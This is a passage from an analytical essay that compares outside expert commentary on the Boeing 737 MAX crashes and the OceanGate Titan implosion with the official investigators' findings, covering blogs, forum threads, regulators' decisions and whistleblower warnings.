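Peter Lemme had supervised avionics work at Boeing and approved equipment on the FAA's behalf before becoming a consultant. In his first long post on the crash, on his blog Satcom Guru, he explained how trim had developed from the Boeing 707 to the previous generation of 737. He warned readers that the post was commentary based on incomplete information, that none of it was known to apply to the MAX, and that the official report would override it. The warning was justified, because he wrote that pulling back on the column should stop a nose-down runaway, which was true of the older aircraft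 but not of the MAX while MCAS was active.

In late November Indonesian investigators showed their parliament several graphs from the flight recorder, and Satcom Guru (2018) published Lemme's step-by-step reading of them. The graphs had separate lines for the pilots' trim commands and the automatic ones, so he could check the published description of MCAS against them. Automatic nose-down trim began when the flaps came up, stopped when the crew lowered them again, and resumed after the crew retracted them. Each time, it returned about five seconds after the pilot's last input. Lemme counted 26 of these cycles. He inferred from the forces on the two control columns that the captain had handed over to the first officer shortly before the dive, and that two long MCAS movements had then gone almost uncorrected. He marked his guesses with phrases such as "if I interpret correctly".

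On November 28, the day the preliminary report came out, Bjorn Fehrm of the aviation analysis site Leeham News asked why the captain hadn't used the runaway checklist (Fehrm, 2018, *Indonesian authorities release preliminary Lion Air crash report*). He pointed out that the captain of the previous flight, who had given the controls to his first officer and was free to watch the trim, still hadn't described it as a runaway in his report. Fehrm concluded that the case for using the checklist was not clear-cut, and predicted that MCAS would not go on relying on "a single, unverified" signal for long.

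Fehrm was less sure about the dive itself. The force readings from the two control columns had suddenly diverged, and he thought the mechanism joining them might have disconnected, as it is designed to do when one side jams. He acknowledged that there might be another cause. Lemme had attributed the divergence to a change in which pilot was flying, a simpler explanation that fits KNKT's account.

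A second forum thread, PPRuNe's *B-737 Speed Trim System* (2018), discussed the sensor. One contributor guessed that the fault was in the computer that processes its signal. Another replied that the stick shaker gets the raw signal by a separate route, so a fault in that computer wouldn't explain why the shaker had gone off too. Others suspected damaged wiring. In the first thread, a regular poster had expected the discarded vane to test as sound because replacing it hadn't fixed the problem. In fact, the old vane had become unreliable in the cold, and its replacement was misaligned.

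The table compares eight specific claims with KNKT's final report.

| Date (2018) | Source | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 7 | PPRuNe | Trim that stops and restarts is not an ordinary runaway | Right. KNKT found that it did not look like a typical one |
| November 8 | PPRuNe | Design and certification played no part in the crash | Wrong. KNKT criticised both |
| November 8 | PPRuNe | A well-trained crew would have coped, using existing procedures | Undecidable. One crew did, slowly, but KNKT rejected Boeing's reliance on this |
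| November 13 | Satcom Guru | Pulling back on the column should stop nose-down trim | Wrong for the MAX while MCAS is active |
| November 27 | Satcom Guru | The captain held the aircraft roughly in trim, and control slipped away after he handed over | Right |
| November 28 | Fehrm | The link between the two columns may have come apart before the dive | Undecidable. KNKT's explanation does not require it |
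| November 29 | PPRuNe | The sensor error most likely came in with the replacement in Denpasar | Right |
| December 4 | PPRuNe | MCAS seems to ignore the cutoff that works when a pilot pulls back | Right |

Most posts contained nothing definite enough to check, so four out of eight is not a success rate. Telling the good posts from the bad ones at the time also took some knowledge, because the wrong claims were made as confidently as the right ones, sometimes by the same people.

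On November 8 and again on November 11, a poster in the first thread suggested that the Lion Air crew might have used the cutout switches too late, with the stabiliser already far nose-down. They would then have had only the hand wheel to move it, and the wheel turns slowly. Another poster had quoted a warning in Boeing's training manual that heavy air loads might require both pilots to turn the wheel. The first poster suggested trying progressively worse trim settings in a simulator to find the point at which a crew could no longer recover. The Lion Air crew never used the switches, so the idea didn't explain their crash. It still deserved more attention than it got, because the simulator trial was a good way to test the remedy that Boeing and the FAA had just given every MAX pilot.

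### What outsiders could not see

Few people in the thread could have run that test. When someone asked why nobody had tried the failure in a simulator, a poster familiar with the equipment explained that MAX simulators ran on Boeing-supplied software with a fixed list of faults, which probably didn't include a bad angle-of-attack vane.

Outsiders could not see Boeing's own tests either. KNKT found that Boeing had assessed an unwanted MCAS activation in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the test pilots faced no stick shaker or conflicting airspeeds. The stabiliser moved by at most 0.6 degrees, the system's original limit, and did not move repeatedly. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the crew would trim it out each time.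 The House committee later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

The union's memo had given the 2.5-degree limit but had not mentioned that Boeing raised it from 0.6 degrees after flight tests showed that the system needed more movement at low speed. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff that MCAS was expanding, but it did not update the main safety analysis of the stabiliser, so the agency's flight-control specialists may not have known. The public learned of the increase from a Seattle Times investigation after the second crash.

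Outsiders also had no access to the severity class Boeing had given unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight. Boeing chose "major", the second-lowest of the four classes described earlier, because it assumed that pilots would react within about three seconds. In the accident the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but the stabiliser kept moving for ten seconds before he used the trim switch. The "major" rating also meant that Boeing did not have to carry out the two more rigorous analyses that trace how single faults spread through a system. On November 8 a PPRuNe poster had asked how that kind of analysis had dealt with a false angle of attack and what it assumed the pilots would do, but Boeing hadn't done one for MCAS.

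KNKT argued that the rating should have been at least "hazardous", which allows about one failure in ten million hours. It estimated that the MAX fleet had flown 500,000 hours, or a million hours of sensor use with two vanes per aircraft, and had suffered one failure. That would be ten times the limit, but one failure is weak evidence for a rate. Boeing's longer record, covering all 737s, included 25 false stall warnings around takeoff in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of angle-of-attack faults. That is roughly one in ten million hours, close to the limit.

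If Boeing had rated the failure "catastrophic", the FAA's single-failure rule would have ruled out the design, and the sensor's reliability would have mattered much less. An outsider could have made this argument in November 2018 from the emergency directive alone, because the FAA wrote in it that one bad reading might end in impact with the ground. A few posters came close to making it. Boeing or the FAA would have answered that a second thing, the pilots' response, also had to go wrong.

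### The pilots' union meets Boeing

The pilots disputed that answer on November 27, when Boeing vice president Mike Sinnett and colleagues met the Allied Pilots Association. Someone there secretly recorded the meeting, and the public heard the recording the following May through CBS News' *New Audio Reveals Pilots Confronting Boeing About 737 Max Features* and other reports.

The pilots were angry that Boeing had not told them about MCAS. "We're the last line of defense to being in that smoking hole," one said, adding that pilots needed the knowledge to do that job. They pressed for a quick change to the software and raised the possibility of grounding the aircraft.

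Sinnett answered that Boeing tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information, and that he didn't know whether understanding the system would have changed the outcome. KNKT later concluded that knowledge of MCAS would have improved the crew's chances. Sinnett also said a pilot might see this failure once in a million miles. He almost certainly didn't mean the figure literally, because an airliner covers about a million miles in a year, and more than 200 MAXs were already in service. On the software, a Boeing employee replied that the company didn't want to do a "crappy job" or fix the wrong thing.

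This concern was reasonable four weeks into the investigation, when the cockpit voice recorder was still on the seabed. A hurried change to flight-control software can introduce new faults. That was a reason to take time over the repair, but it did not settle whether passengers should fly on the aircraft in the meantime.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

FAA staff completed a risk assessment on that question the following week, on December 3, but it stayed internal until a congressional hearing a year later. According to the House committee's final report, the assessment found that if MCAS wasn't changed, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA's own standard is that not even one catastrophic failure should be expected in that time.

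The FAA nevertheless let the MAX fly while Boeing prepared new software. It had described the emergency directive as an interim measure, and it expected pilots who knew about the problem to handle it. The FAA's estimate also covered several decades, and it implied that a crash in the next few months was unlikely. Airlines had only a few hundred MAXs at the time and would eventually have thousands, so most of the 15 projected crashes were far in the future, by which time Boeing would have fixed the software.

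Those figures depended on the FAA's assumption that about 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. By then two crews were known to have faced the failure, and one of them had crashed. Neither had been told about MCAS, so crews who had read the directive may have been more likely to respond correctly. But Boeing's original analysis had also relied on an assumption about how pilots would react, and the Lion Air flight had just shown it to be wrong.

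The outside analysts put little pressure on this decision. Someone on PPRuNe called for grounding on November 8, because nobody could guarantee that pilots would recover in time at low altitude. The reply was that no aircraft comes with such a guarantee and that every type depends on its crew when systems fail. Most of the better-informed critics seem to have accepted the directive as a stopgap. Lemme explained the failure in his November posts without asking regulators to act, and Fehrm wrote that MAX crews now knew what to do. The union raised grounding, but in a private meeting with the manufacturer, which had no duty to publish its answer. The FAA did not have to respond to a forum thread or a blog, and people outside the agency could not challenge its risk estimate because they had never seen it.

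The third crew to face the failure, on the Ethiopian flight in March, did use the cutout switches. Ethiopian investigators reported that the pilots then tried the hand wheel but could not trim the aircraft with it.

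## Boeing 737 MAX: what outside comment changed after the grounding

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash, and kept it grounded until November 2020. During those twenty months, journalists, prosecutors and safety regulators took up points that pilots and bloggers had been making since the previous winter. Boeing also rewrote MCAS much as its critics had suggested, though it had begun that work months before the grounding.

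### The Seattle Times and the safety assessment

On March 17 *The Seattle Times* published an investigation by its aerospace reporter, Dominic Gates. It was among the articles that won the newspaper the 2020 Pulitzer Prize for national reporting (The Pulitzer Prizes, 2020). Unlike the forum posters and Peter Lemme, Gates had found people who knew the contents of Boeing's system safety assessment for MCAS. These current and former engineers, several of them at the FAA, spoke anonymously to protect their jobs.

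The assessment still listed MCAS's original limit of 0.6 degrees, although pilots had known since November that the actual limit was 2.5 degrees. "None of the engineers were aware of a higher limit," an FAA engineer told Gates. Neither the pilots nor the FAA's engineers could have spotted the discrepancy alone.

Gates also reported that the assessment did not account for MCAS restarting each time a pilot responded. Lemme, whom Gates quoted by name, said the restarts gave the system "unlimited authority".

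The third criticism was that the system relied on one sensor. Boeing had rated a false activation "major" in normal flight but "hazardous" in a steep, banked descent. A former Boeing engineer who had worked on the certification said that a "major" rating allows one failure in 100,000 hours, which nearly any single sensor can meet, while the stricter "hazardous" limit typically requires two separate inputs. Lemme said he didn't think a hazardous failure that depended on one sensor "passes muster". He suggested comparing the two vanes, or checking the reading while the aircraft taxied, when the angle should be zero. Data from the Lion Air flight recorder supported his suggestion, since the vanes had already disagreed by about 20 degrees on the ground.

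The anonymous engineers supplied the facts about the document, and Lemme helped explain why they mattered. *The Seattle Times* had asked Boeing and the FAA about the details eleven days before publication and four days before the Ethiopian crash. The FAA replied that it had followed its standard process. Boeing complained of "some significant mischaracterizations" but didn't identify them. Its complaint had some merit on one point, because its engineers had considered repeated activation, though they misjudged it.

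Lemme changed his own mind about this. He had first supposed that Boeing somehow overlooked the failure. In October 2019, after reading the Indonesian report and the international regulators' review, he wrote on Satcom Guru that Boeing had considered every hazard the Lion Air crew met and had stated its assumptions openly. He thought the assumptions were the problem, and one of them involved some odd arithmetic. Boeing put the chance of an airliner being outside its normal range of flight at one in 1,000, and used that figure to relax the limit for the "hazardous" case:

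10⁻⁷ failures per hour ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ failures per hour.

The result was one permitted failure in 10,000 hours, ten times the rate that the "major" rating permitted for the less dangerous case. The regulators' panel had objected to this too, believing that the one-in-1,000 figure from FAA guidance was meant for choosing flight tests. Nobody outside Boeing and its regulators could have found this step before the official reports described it.

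### Six hours with the prosecutors

On April 1, 2019, a federal agent served Lemme with a grand jury subpoena for every document, email, recording and text message he had about the MAX. Gates and Miletich (2019) reported in *Grand jury subpoena shows sweep of Boeing 737 criminal probe* that this was the first documented confirmation that a grand jury was investigating. They thought it highly unusual for prosecutors to approach someone with no direct knowledge of the aircraft's development.

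Lemme handed over his records. He never appeared before the grand jury, but on May 10 two prosecutors from the Justice Department's Fraud Section questioned him for six hours, with at least one federal agent present. Miletich (2019) reported in *Kirkland consultant questioned in criminal probe of Boeing crashes* that one member of the team brought a notebook with Lemme's name on it and 22 tabs of excerpts from his material. Most of the questions were about Boeing's processes, and some were about the March 17 article.

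The prosecutors evidently used Lemme's analysis to understand the aircraft, but little suggests that it shaped their case. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. The charge concerned what two Boeing pilots had concealed from the FAA group that sets training requirements. Lemme could not have learned of this concealment from the flight data.

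Boeing had outlined its new software in late March. Gates and Miletich wrote that it addressed every detail the Seattle Times article had criticised. MCAS would use both vanes, activate only once for each high reading, and never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots couldn't hold the nose up with the column alone. Boeing denied that the original design had been inadequate and said the changes made the system "more robust".

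The dates suggest that the article did not prompt the fix. Gates himself reported that Boeing had been developing the software since soon after the Lion Air crash, and that the FAA had already described the main changes to legislators. Boeing's engineers also had the flight data and knew the design, so they would probably have arrived at the same changes without outside help. The outside critics had correctly identified what needed changing, but it is impossible to tell whether they made Boeing act faster.

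### The System Safety List comes late

The engineers on the System Safety List, many of whom assess this kind of document for a living, seem to have contributed little before the grounding. Their main thread on MCAS began on March 18, when Kästner (2019), in *B737M MCAS*, posted a link to the Seattle Times article and called it "quite interesting". The earliest known message about the MAX is from March 14, though members may have discussed the Lion Air crash over the winter. *March 2019 Archives by date* (System Safety Mailing List, 2019) lists 35 messages, eight of which name the aircraft in the subject line.

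After a list member wrote that both aircraft had "porpoised" in the same way, Peter Ladkin (2019) urged caution in his March 14 message, *B738M & B739M*. An aerodynamicist had told him that the tracking data from the Ethiopian flight seemed to show a growing oscillation, which is not what a crew struggling against MCAS would produce. The doubt was reasonable given so little data, but it was mistaken. Within weeks Ladkin told the list that the Ethiopian aircraft had also had a false angle-of-attack reading. He also recommended the PPRuNe thread on the crash, estimating that a couple of dozen of its thousand or so posts were helpful. Some of the list's early information about MCAS therefore came from the pilots' forum.

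Ladkin then began asking questions that the newspapers had not. On March 19, he pointed out in *B737M MCAS* (Ladkin, 2019) that too many articles were calling MCAS a stall-protection system, much as Gates had, although Boeing had added it to meet the rule on control forces. He was more interested in the angle-of-attack sensor. Its readings had been useful but not critical on earlier 737s, and he wanted to know whether Boeing had raised the sensing equipment to the highest design assurance level, the one for equipment whose failure could be catastrophic, once MCAS depended on it. He suspected it had not. The same question is useful for almost any modified product, because a new function can make an unchanged part far more important.

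In April, Ladkin (2019) turned to the failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace what happens next. In *Boeing 737 Max Problems with Faulty AoA sensing*, he wrote that someone had got the analysis wrong, but he found it hard to see how. Either Boeing's engineers had not considered a false sensor reading, the obvious failure to start with, or they had considered it and missed a nearly certain consequence. Either mistake was so basic that he wondered how good the other analyses for the MAX were, and whether other aircraft types had the same weakness.

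Ladkin had assumed that such an analysis existed for MCAS, but Boeing had not been required to do one because the system was rated "major". His wider worry was still reasonable, since other systems could have avoided the same scrutiny because of the same rating.

Members also disagreed about what Boeing had failed to do. In July 2020 Olwen Morgan, a regular contributor, argued that Boeing had believed MCAS was safe without properly looking for reasons it might not be. Morgan proposed stress tests in which specialists would devise unexpected reactions by the crew. Ladkin (2020), in *At least PBL is now talking to me again*, called such suggestions pointless because Boeing "knew all they needed to know technically" by March 2016. In a second message that day, Ladkin added that aircraft makers already employ test pilots to do what Morgan wanted. Test pilots had already discovered how dangerous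 a slow response to MCAS could be.

Ladkin, citing the Transportation Department's inspector general, was right that Boeing knew about the danger. But he conceded that Boeing had assumed crews would recognise the problem, which they did in the simulator but not in service. That concession is compatible with Morgan's proposal. Boeing's simulator trials left out the other warnings, so they were a poor test of whether an ordinary crew would recognise the problem. Lemme, who had worked with test pilots, had made a similar complaint on Satcom Guru, writing that a team that sets out to follow the steps that lead to a pass will get one, and will then use the data to justify its assumptions.

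### An article that blamed the programmers

Gregory Travis, a software developer and private pilot, wrote one of the most widely shared outside analyses of the crashes. He published the first version, *The Case of the 737 MAX* (Travis, 2019), on Medium on April 7. *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineering association, ran an article based on it later that month. Travis rightly criticized the reliance on one of two sensors. But he also found it astounding that none of the programmers seemed to have suggested using both, and concluded that they were "obviously terribly far out of their league".

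The security expert Bruce Schneier recommended the article to his readers on April 22, calling it the best he had read on the software causes (Schneier 2019, *Excellent Analysis of the Boeing 737 Max Software Problems*). The technology columnist John Naughton also commended it, and Techdirt's *Shoddy Software Is Eating The World, And People Are Dying* praised its "extremely clear explanation". All three writers knew a lot about software, but none specialized in aircraft certification.

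People who knew avionics objected within hours in the comments on Schneier's blog. One, who had written flight-control software for five years, was willing to bet that the MCAS code did exactly what its specification required. Another explained that system engineers at an aircraft manufacturer decide what the software must do, and programmers implement it. This commenter wrote that if a programmer had questioned the reliance on a single sensor, the system engineers would have replied that they had already analysed a sensor failure and found it manageable. The official reports later showed that Boeing had reached that conclusion.

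Travis joined the discussion the same afternoon. He explained that he had written the magazine article in a hotel room in March, just after the Ethiopian crash, when incompetence was the only explanation he could think of. He now thought Boeing had deliberately chosen a single input so that pilots would not need new training, a view that did not appear in the article. He still asked whether programmers who carried out such a decision shared the blame.

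On April 30 Ladkin published a longer rebuttal in the RISKS Digest and on his own blog. He summarised it for the list in Ladkin (2019), *IEEE Spectrum article on the Boeing 737 MAX*, where he noted several technical mistakes, mostly about aerodynamics, and doubted that the programmers had played any part. Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, thought Ladkin had been a little hard on Travis. In Bishop (2019), *IEEE Spectrum article on the Boeing 737 MAX*, he agreed that angle-of-attack sensors don't fail "all the time" on any one aircraft, but argued that such failures are quite common across a whole fleet. A pilot might never meet one in a career, and would therefore need training to handle it. Lemme's later count of 30 false high readings in 18 years across Boeing's models is consistent with Bishop's description.

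Schneier added a link to "a rebuttal of sorts" on the day Ladkin's essay came out, and two weeks later he also recommended the comments. He left the original praise and the headline in place. The mistake about programmers mattered because it suggested that better programmers were the remedy, when they would have implemented the same flawed requirements.

A related misunderstanding, that the MAX was unstable and relied on MCAS to stabilise it, lasted longer. One of Schneier's commenters took this from the article. In November 2020, in a discussion titled *FAA chief '100% confident' of 737 MAX safety as flights to resume*, Morgan (2020) was still asking why the aircraft needed MCAS if it wasn't unstable at certain speeds and angles. Ladkin accused Morgan of being deliberately obtuse. The FAA had explained ten days earlier that MCAS is there to satisfy the rule on control forces, and that the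 aircraft can still fly and land safely without it.

### About 230 comments and two corrected checklists

That explanation appears in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that let the MAX return to service. The FAA published a draft on August 6, 2020, and took comments until September 21. It received about 230 submissions, most from individuals. Pilots' unions, airlines, two foreign regulators and the families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight also commented.

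The final rule differed from the draft "in minor respects". The FAA simplified one emergency checklist, corrected its grammar and typing errors, and fixed a typing error in another. Even these changes came partly from insiders. Pilots and officials from four aviation authorities had tried out the procedures in September and identified three possible refinements to the first checklist.

The FAA responded to the comments at length. Some people had asked for things that were already in the draft. One suggestion, that each flight computer use a single vane and pilots switch between computers, would have restored the original fault. In one of the more searching comments, someone asked what would happen if the vanes disagreed by slightly less than 5.5 degrees, the difference at which the new software switches MCAS off. The FAA replied that it had tested this and found the design safe, but gave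 no test results that the commenter could check. A group of senators had already complained about the lack of transparency in the FAA's decisions, in a comment released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2020).

Reviewers with an official role had much more influence, and had it earlier. The FAA had set up a Technical Advisory Board of experts who had not worked on the original certification, including some from NASA and the US Air Force. The FAA had to resolve, to the board's satisfaction, every finding the board considered necessary for the aircraft's return. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, had no power to compel changes, but in September 2019 it made seven recommendations on how manufacturers assess pilots' reactions to failures. A year later, the NTSB reported "positive progress". By the time the public could comment, Boeing and the FAA had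 been working on the redesign for well over a year.

### The request for a third reading

Many commenters, among them the Ethiopian families and the British Airline Pilots' Association, wanted the MAX to have at least three angle-of-attack readings. Two conflicting readings don't show which one is wrong, but a computer with three can discard the one that disagrees with the others and keep working. Some proposed a third vane, and others a "synthetic" value calculated from other instruments, like the one on the Boeing 777 that a PPRuNe poster had pointed out in 2018.

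The FAA refused, arguing that a system must keep working after any single failure if the aircraft can't fly safely without it, but may switch off if the aircraft can. The FAA had found through analysis, simulation and flight tests that the MAX could continue flying and land safely without MCAS, so the computer didn't need to determine which vane was right. If the two vanes' readings differed by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer would disable MCAS for the rest of the flight and alert the crew. Mechanics would have to repair the fault before the next flight.

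The agency then considered how MCAS could still activate wrongly with two vanes. If birds broke one vane and then the other, the first break would disable MCAS. If both vanes failed at the same moment and in the same way, the computer would detect no disagreement and MCAS would activate, but only once, and the pilots could hold the nose up with the column alone. MCAS would keep working with a single vane only if the computer detected an electrical fault in the other. A further, undetected failure on the same flight would be "extremely improbable", and again MCAS would activate only once.

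This is a strong answer for MCAS, but other systems use the same readings. A bad vane can still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays, as happened on both accident flights. According to AirInsight, Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank made this point in his comment and recommended either a third sensor or calculated values like those on the Boeing 787. Lemme had also concluded on Satcom Guru that the answer was probably a third source, "possibly synthetic". Because the FAA had defined the unsafe condition as repeated nose-down trim caused by one false reading, it could fully correct that condition and still leave much of the confusion in the cockpit.

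### Ewbank, Pierson and later criticism

Ewbank, a Boeing insider, said he had pressed the company to put synthetic airspeed on the MAX years before the crashes, and that managers had rejected it because of cost and pilot training. He filed an internal ethics complaint after the Ethiopian crash and wrote to the Senate in 2020. AviationPros reported in *Union for FAA's Safety Engineers Urges More Changes to Boeing 737 Max* (2020) that the union for the FAA's certification engineers then made many of the same arguments. It wanted the FAA to withdraw the exceptions that had allowed the MAX to keep an old-fashioned cockpit warning system. Boeing had estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion in pilot training, and the union replied that the crashes had cost more than that. The main North American pilots' union, however, supported the FAA's plan with small changes.

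None of Ewbank's main requests got into the 2020 rule, but in December 2022 Congress granted part of what he and others had sought. It required the MAX to have a synthetic angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have to modify existing aircraft within three years of the FAA certifying the largest version, the MAX 10. In return, Congress let Boeing keep the old warning system on the versions still awaiting approval. European regulators share the credit because they had also pressed for a third angle-of-attack reading.

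Ed Pierson, a former manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, thought everyone was concentrating too much on MCAS. In *Boeing 737 MAX – Still Not Fixed*, Pierson (2021) asked why two nearly new aircraft had suffered sensor and electrical faults. He described a factory short of parts and electricians, with some 50 unfinished aircraft parked outside, and suggested that bad wiring might have caused the false readings. He also counted 13 other safety incidents on new MAXs, for a total of 15 including the crashes, in a fleet of 371. He called this record unprecedented but gave no comparable figure for any other new aircraft.

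Pierson's theory about the sensors is doubtful for Lion Air. He was right that a replacement vane couldn't explain faults from before its installation. But investigators had found a broken wire inside the original sensor, which explains those faults, and the constant error afterwards fits a misaligned replacement. The Ethiopian case is less settled. The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees within a second, and the vane's heater failed at about the same time. In their final report, in December 2022, the Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults dating from production. The NTSB disputed this and concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the vane. The FAA had explained in its 2020 rule that a broken vane produces a falsely high reading because a counterweight inside the sensor drops.

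Later events gave more support to Pierson's general warning about the factory. In the spring of 2021 airlines had to take dozens of recently returned MAXs out of service because of an electrical grounding fault introduced in production. That October he sent his report, with an addendum on the fault, to the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, ten weeks after delivery, because workers at Renton had removed four bolts and not put them back.

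## The Titan submersible: an expert warning that changed nothing

Dozens of specialists put their concerns about the Titan in writing more than five years before anyone died, whereas most of the outside criticism of the 737 MAX came after the first crash. The Titan was a small submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. On June 18, 2023, it imploded about 3,350 metres down in the North Atlantic, killing all five people on board. The pilot was Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, the American company that had designed and built the submersible.

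Submersibles that go this deep usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. The Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder, glued at each end to a titanium ring and closed with titanium domes. OceanGate built two of these hulls. The first was finished in early 2018 and cracked the following year, without having visited the *Titanic*. The second imploded. The warnings of 2018 were therefore about the first hull, which had the same material and basic design as the one that imploded.

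### Classing, and what OceanGate offered instead

A classification society, such as the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) or the Norway-based DNV, publishes technical rules for vessels and checks whether a vessel meets them. The owner pays for the checks. To "class" a submersible, the society's engineers review the drawings and calculations, and its surveyors inspect the construction and witness pressure tests. The surveyors return periodically, and an owner who neglects repairs can lose the classification. The Bahamas and Japan are among the countries that require submersibles to be classed, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026. Other countries let the owner decide whether to have a submersible classed.

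OceanGate knew the classification system, having advertised an earlier submersible, the Antipodes, as classed by ABS. When it launched the Titan, it planned "deep sea certification in the Bahamas" for April 2018, according to ON&T's *OceanGate Launches 5-Man Submersible Titan to Survey the RMS Titanic*, but no society ever classed the vessel. The company defended this in a blog post, *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019). It argued that operators cause most accidents at sea, but that classification societies check only the vessel. It also objected that approving a new design can take years, and that educating outsiders about every innovation before testing it was "anathema to rapid innovation".

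OceanGate relied instead on a monitoring system, which the company's product page, *Titan*, called an "unparalleled safety feature". According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), eight acoustic sensors picked up noises in the hull, and strain gauges measured how much it deformed under pressure. The pilot's display turned yellow when a sensor had counted about 30 loud noises, and red above 50. In June 2018 an acoustic testing consultant assured OceanGate in writing that the system should detect an impending failure early enough to prevent a catastrophe. An engineer from a University of Washington laboratory that had worked with the company disagreed, telling investigators that the readings could help staff decide between dives whether the hull was still fit for use, but could not predict a sudden failure during a dive.

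In December 2018 Rush dived alone to 3,939 metres in the first hull, and OceanGate announced that the dive "completely" validated its engineering. The log showed 153 noises per sensor, about three times the red threshold that staff later described. One successful dive is also very weak evidence that a hull can survive many. By 2023 the second hull had reached the depth of the *Titanic* 13 times, but 13 successes can't rule out a one-in-five chance of failure on each dive at 95 percent confidence. That calculation assumes the hull doesn't weaken with use.

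### The letter of March 2018

At a conference in February 2018, people in the submersible industry discussed what to do about OceanGate, with ideas ranging from legal action to simply voicing concern. Will Kohnen, who chaired the submersibles committee of the Marine Technology Society, a professional association, then drafted a letter to Rush (Michigan Public, 2023). *OceanGate was warned of potential ‘catastrophic’ problems with Titanic mission*, a New York Times story carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reported more than three dozen signatories, including oceanographers and executives of submersible companies. The U.S. Coast Guard put the number at more than 20.

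The one-page text is dated March 27, and investigators published it as an exhibit (Marine Technology Society, 2018). The signatories expressed "unanimous concern" that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could have consequences ranging "from minor to catastrophic". Their most specific objection was to the company's marketing claim that the Titan would meet or exceed DNV's safety standards. They called the claim "at minimum, misleading to the public" because OceanGate didn't appear to intend to follow DNV's rules.

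They asked OceanGate at least to run a programme of prototype tests that DNV or ABS would review and witness. They did not insist on full classing, and accepted that performance tests were a valid way to verify new technology. They also acknowledged their own interest, writing that a single accident could undo a reputation the industry had built over 40 years. Some of them ran submersible companies, so Rush could have seen them as established firms protecting their position, but that was no reason to refuse the tests.

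The U.S. Coast Guard found that the society never formally sent the letter, because its board thought the letter fell outside the by-laws. The New York Times, however, reported that the committee had sent it. A draft did reach Rush, who phoned Kohnen to complain and say he was leaving the association. Kohnen told him that he couldn't leave, since he had never paid to join, and that he had "a responsibility to everybody".

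OceanGate did not set up the testing programme. It became more open about the lack of classification, as its 2019 blog post shows, but there is no sign that the letter was the reason.

### Lochridge's complaint

A separate warning had come from inside the company two months earlier. David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot, inspected the first Titan and on January 18, 2018, submitted a report listing 26 items that needed correction or further attention. He wanted OceanGate to deal with them before any trials. The next day he argued with Rush and other managers for two hours, pressing for more tests of the hull. OceanGate fired him on January 23.

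In February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that handles claims of retaliation against whistleblowers. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation. Its investigator emailed a contact at the Coast Guard, but the contact never received the message. In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him of sharing confidential information with OSHA. He withdrew his complaint in December because of the toll of the legal battle.

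Lochridge had examined the submersible himself, whereas the signatories relied mostly on OceanGate's public statements and presentations. He also complained to an agency that had a duty to investigate. The U.S. Coast Guard called the failure to do so a missed opportunity, because early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its *Titanic* expeditions.

### Which warnings matched the causes

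In July 2022, people inside the Titan heard a loud bang as it neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive (counting dives with its first hull). The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concluded that layers of the hull's carbon fibre had probably separated. The hull suffered further damage from an unknown cause after dive 82, and it buckled on dive 88. The Coast Guard was less sure where the failure began, and thought it was in either the carbon fibre near the front or a glued joint there. Both agencies blamed inadequate engineering and OceanGate's failure to understand its own monitoring data.

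These findings support the letter's main request, which was for properly witnessed tests. The NTSB found that OceanGate had tested the hull too little to know how strong or durable it was. The signatories were also right to object to misleading claims. The Coast Guard counted among the causes of the disaster Rush's misrepresentations, including his practice of adding the first hull's 49 dives to the second hull's record.

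But the signatories did not predict how the Titan would fail. Experts had questioned the carbon fibre at a society meeting in 2017, yet the letter contains nothing about the material, wear from repeated dives or the monitoring system. Its phrase "from minor to catastrophic" covers almost any accident. A single witnessed test might have been falsely reassuring, because the first hull survived an unoccupied descent to 4,000 metres in June 2018 but cracked within a year. OceanGate would have had to put a test hull through many deep dives, or the equivalent in a pressure chamber, to find out how long it would last.

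Karl Stanley, who ran his own submersible in Honduras, gave a more precise warning in April 2019. He had joined Rush on a dive to 3,760 metres and heard cracking sounds like gunshots. He emailed Rush that the sounds seemed to come from a defect in one part of the hull, which might be getting weaker. Less than six weeks later, a pilot found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate cancelled that summer's expedition and told customers that the cause was a problem with the support ship. Stanley's warning concerned only the first hull, and it was correct. OceanGate again kept diving after hearing a worrying noise from the second hull.

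Lochridge was right to demand more testing, but some of his other points are harder to judge. In his response to OceanGate's lawsuit, he argued that the acoustic system might give only milliseconds of warning before an implosion. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that OceanGate had never shown the system would consistently give a crew time to surface, and that it didn't work as intended on the last dive. But the strain gauges had recorded a clear change in the hull after dive 80, eleven months before the implosion. OceanGate missed it because staff plotted strain against time rather than depth. Lochridge also objected to the acrylic window, which its manufacturer would certify only to 1,300 metres. The Coast Guard criticised the window too, but concluded that the failure probably began elsewhere.

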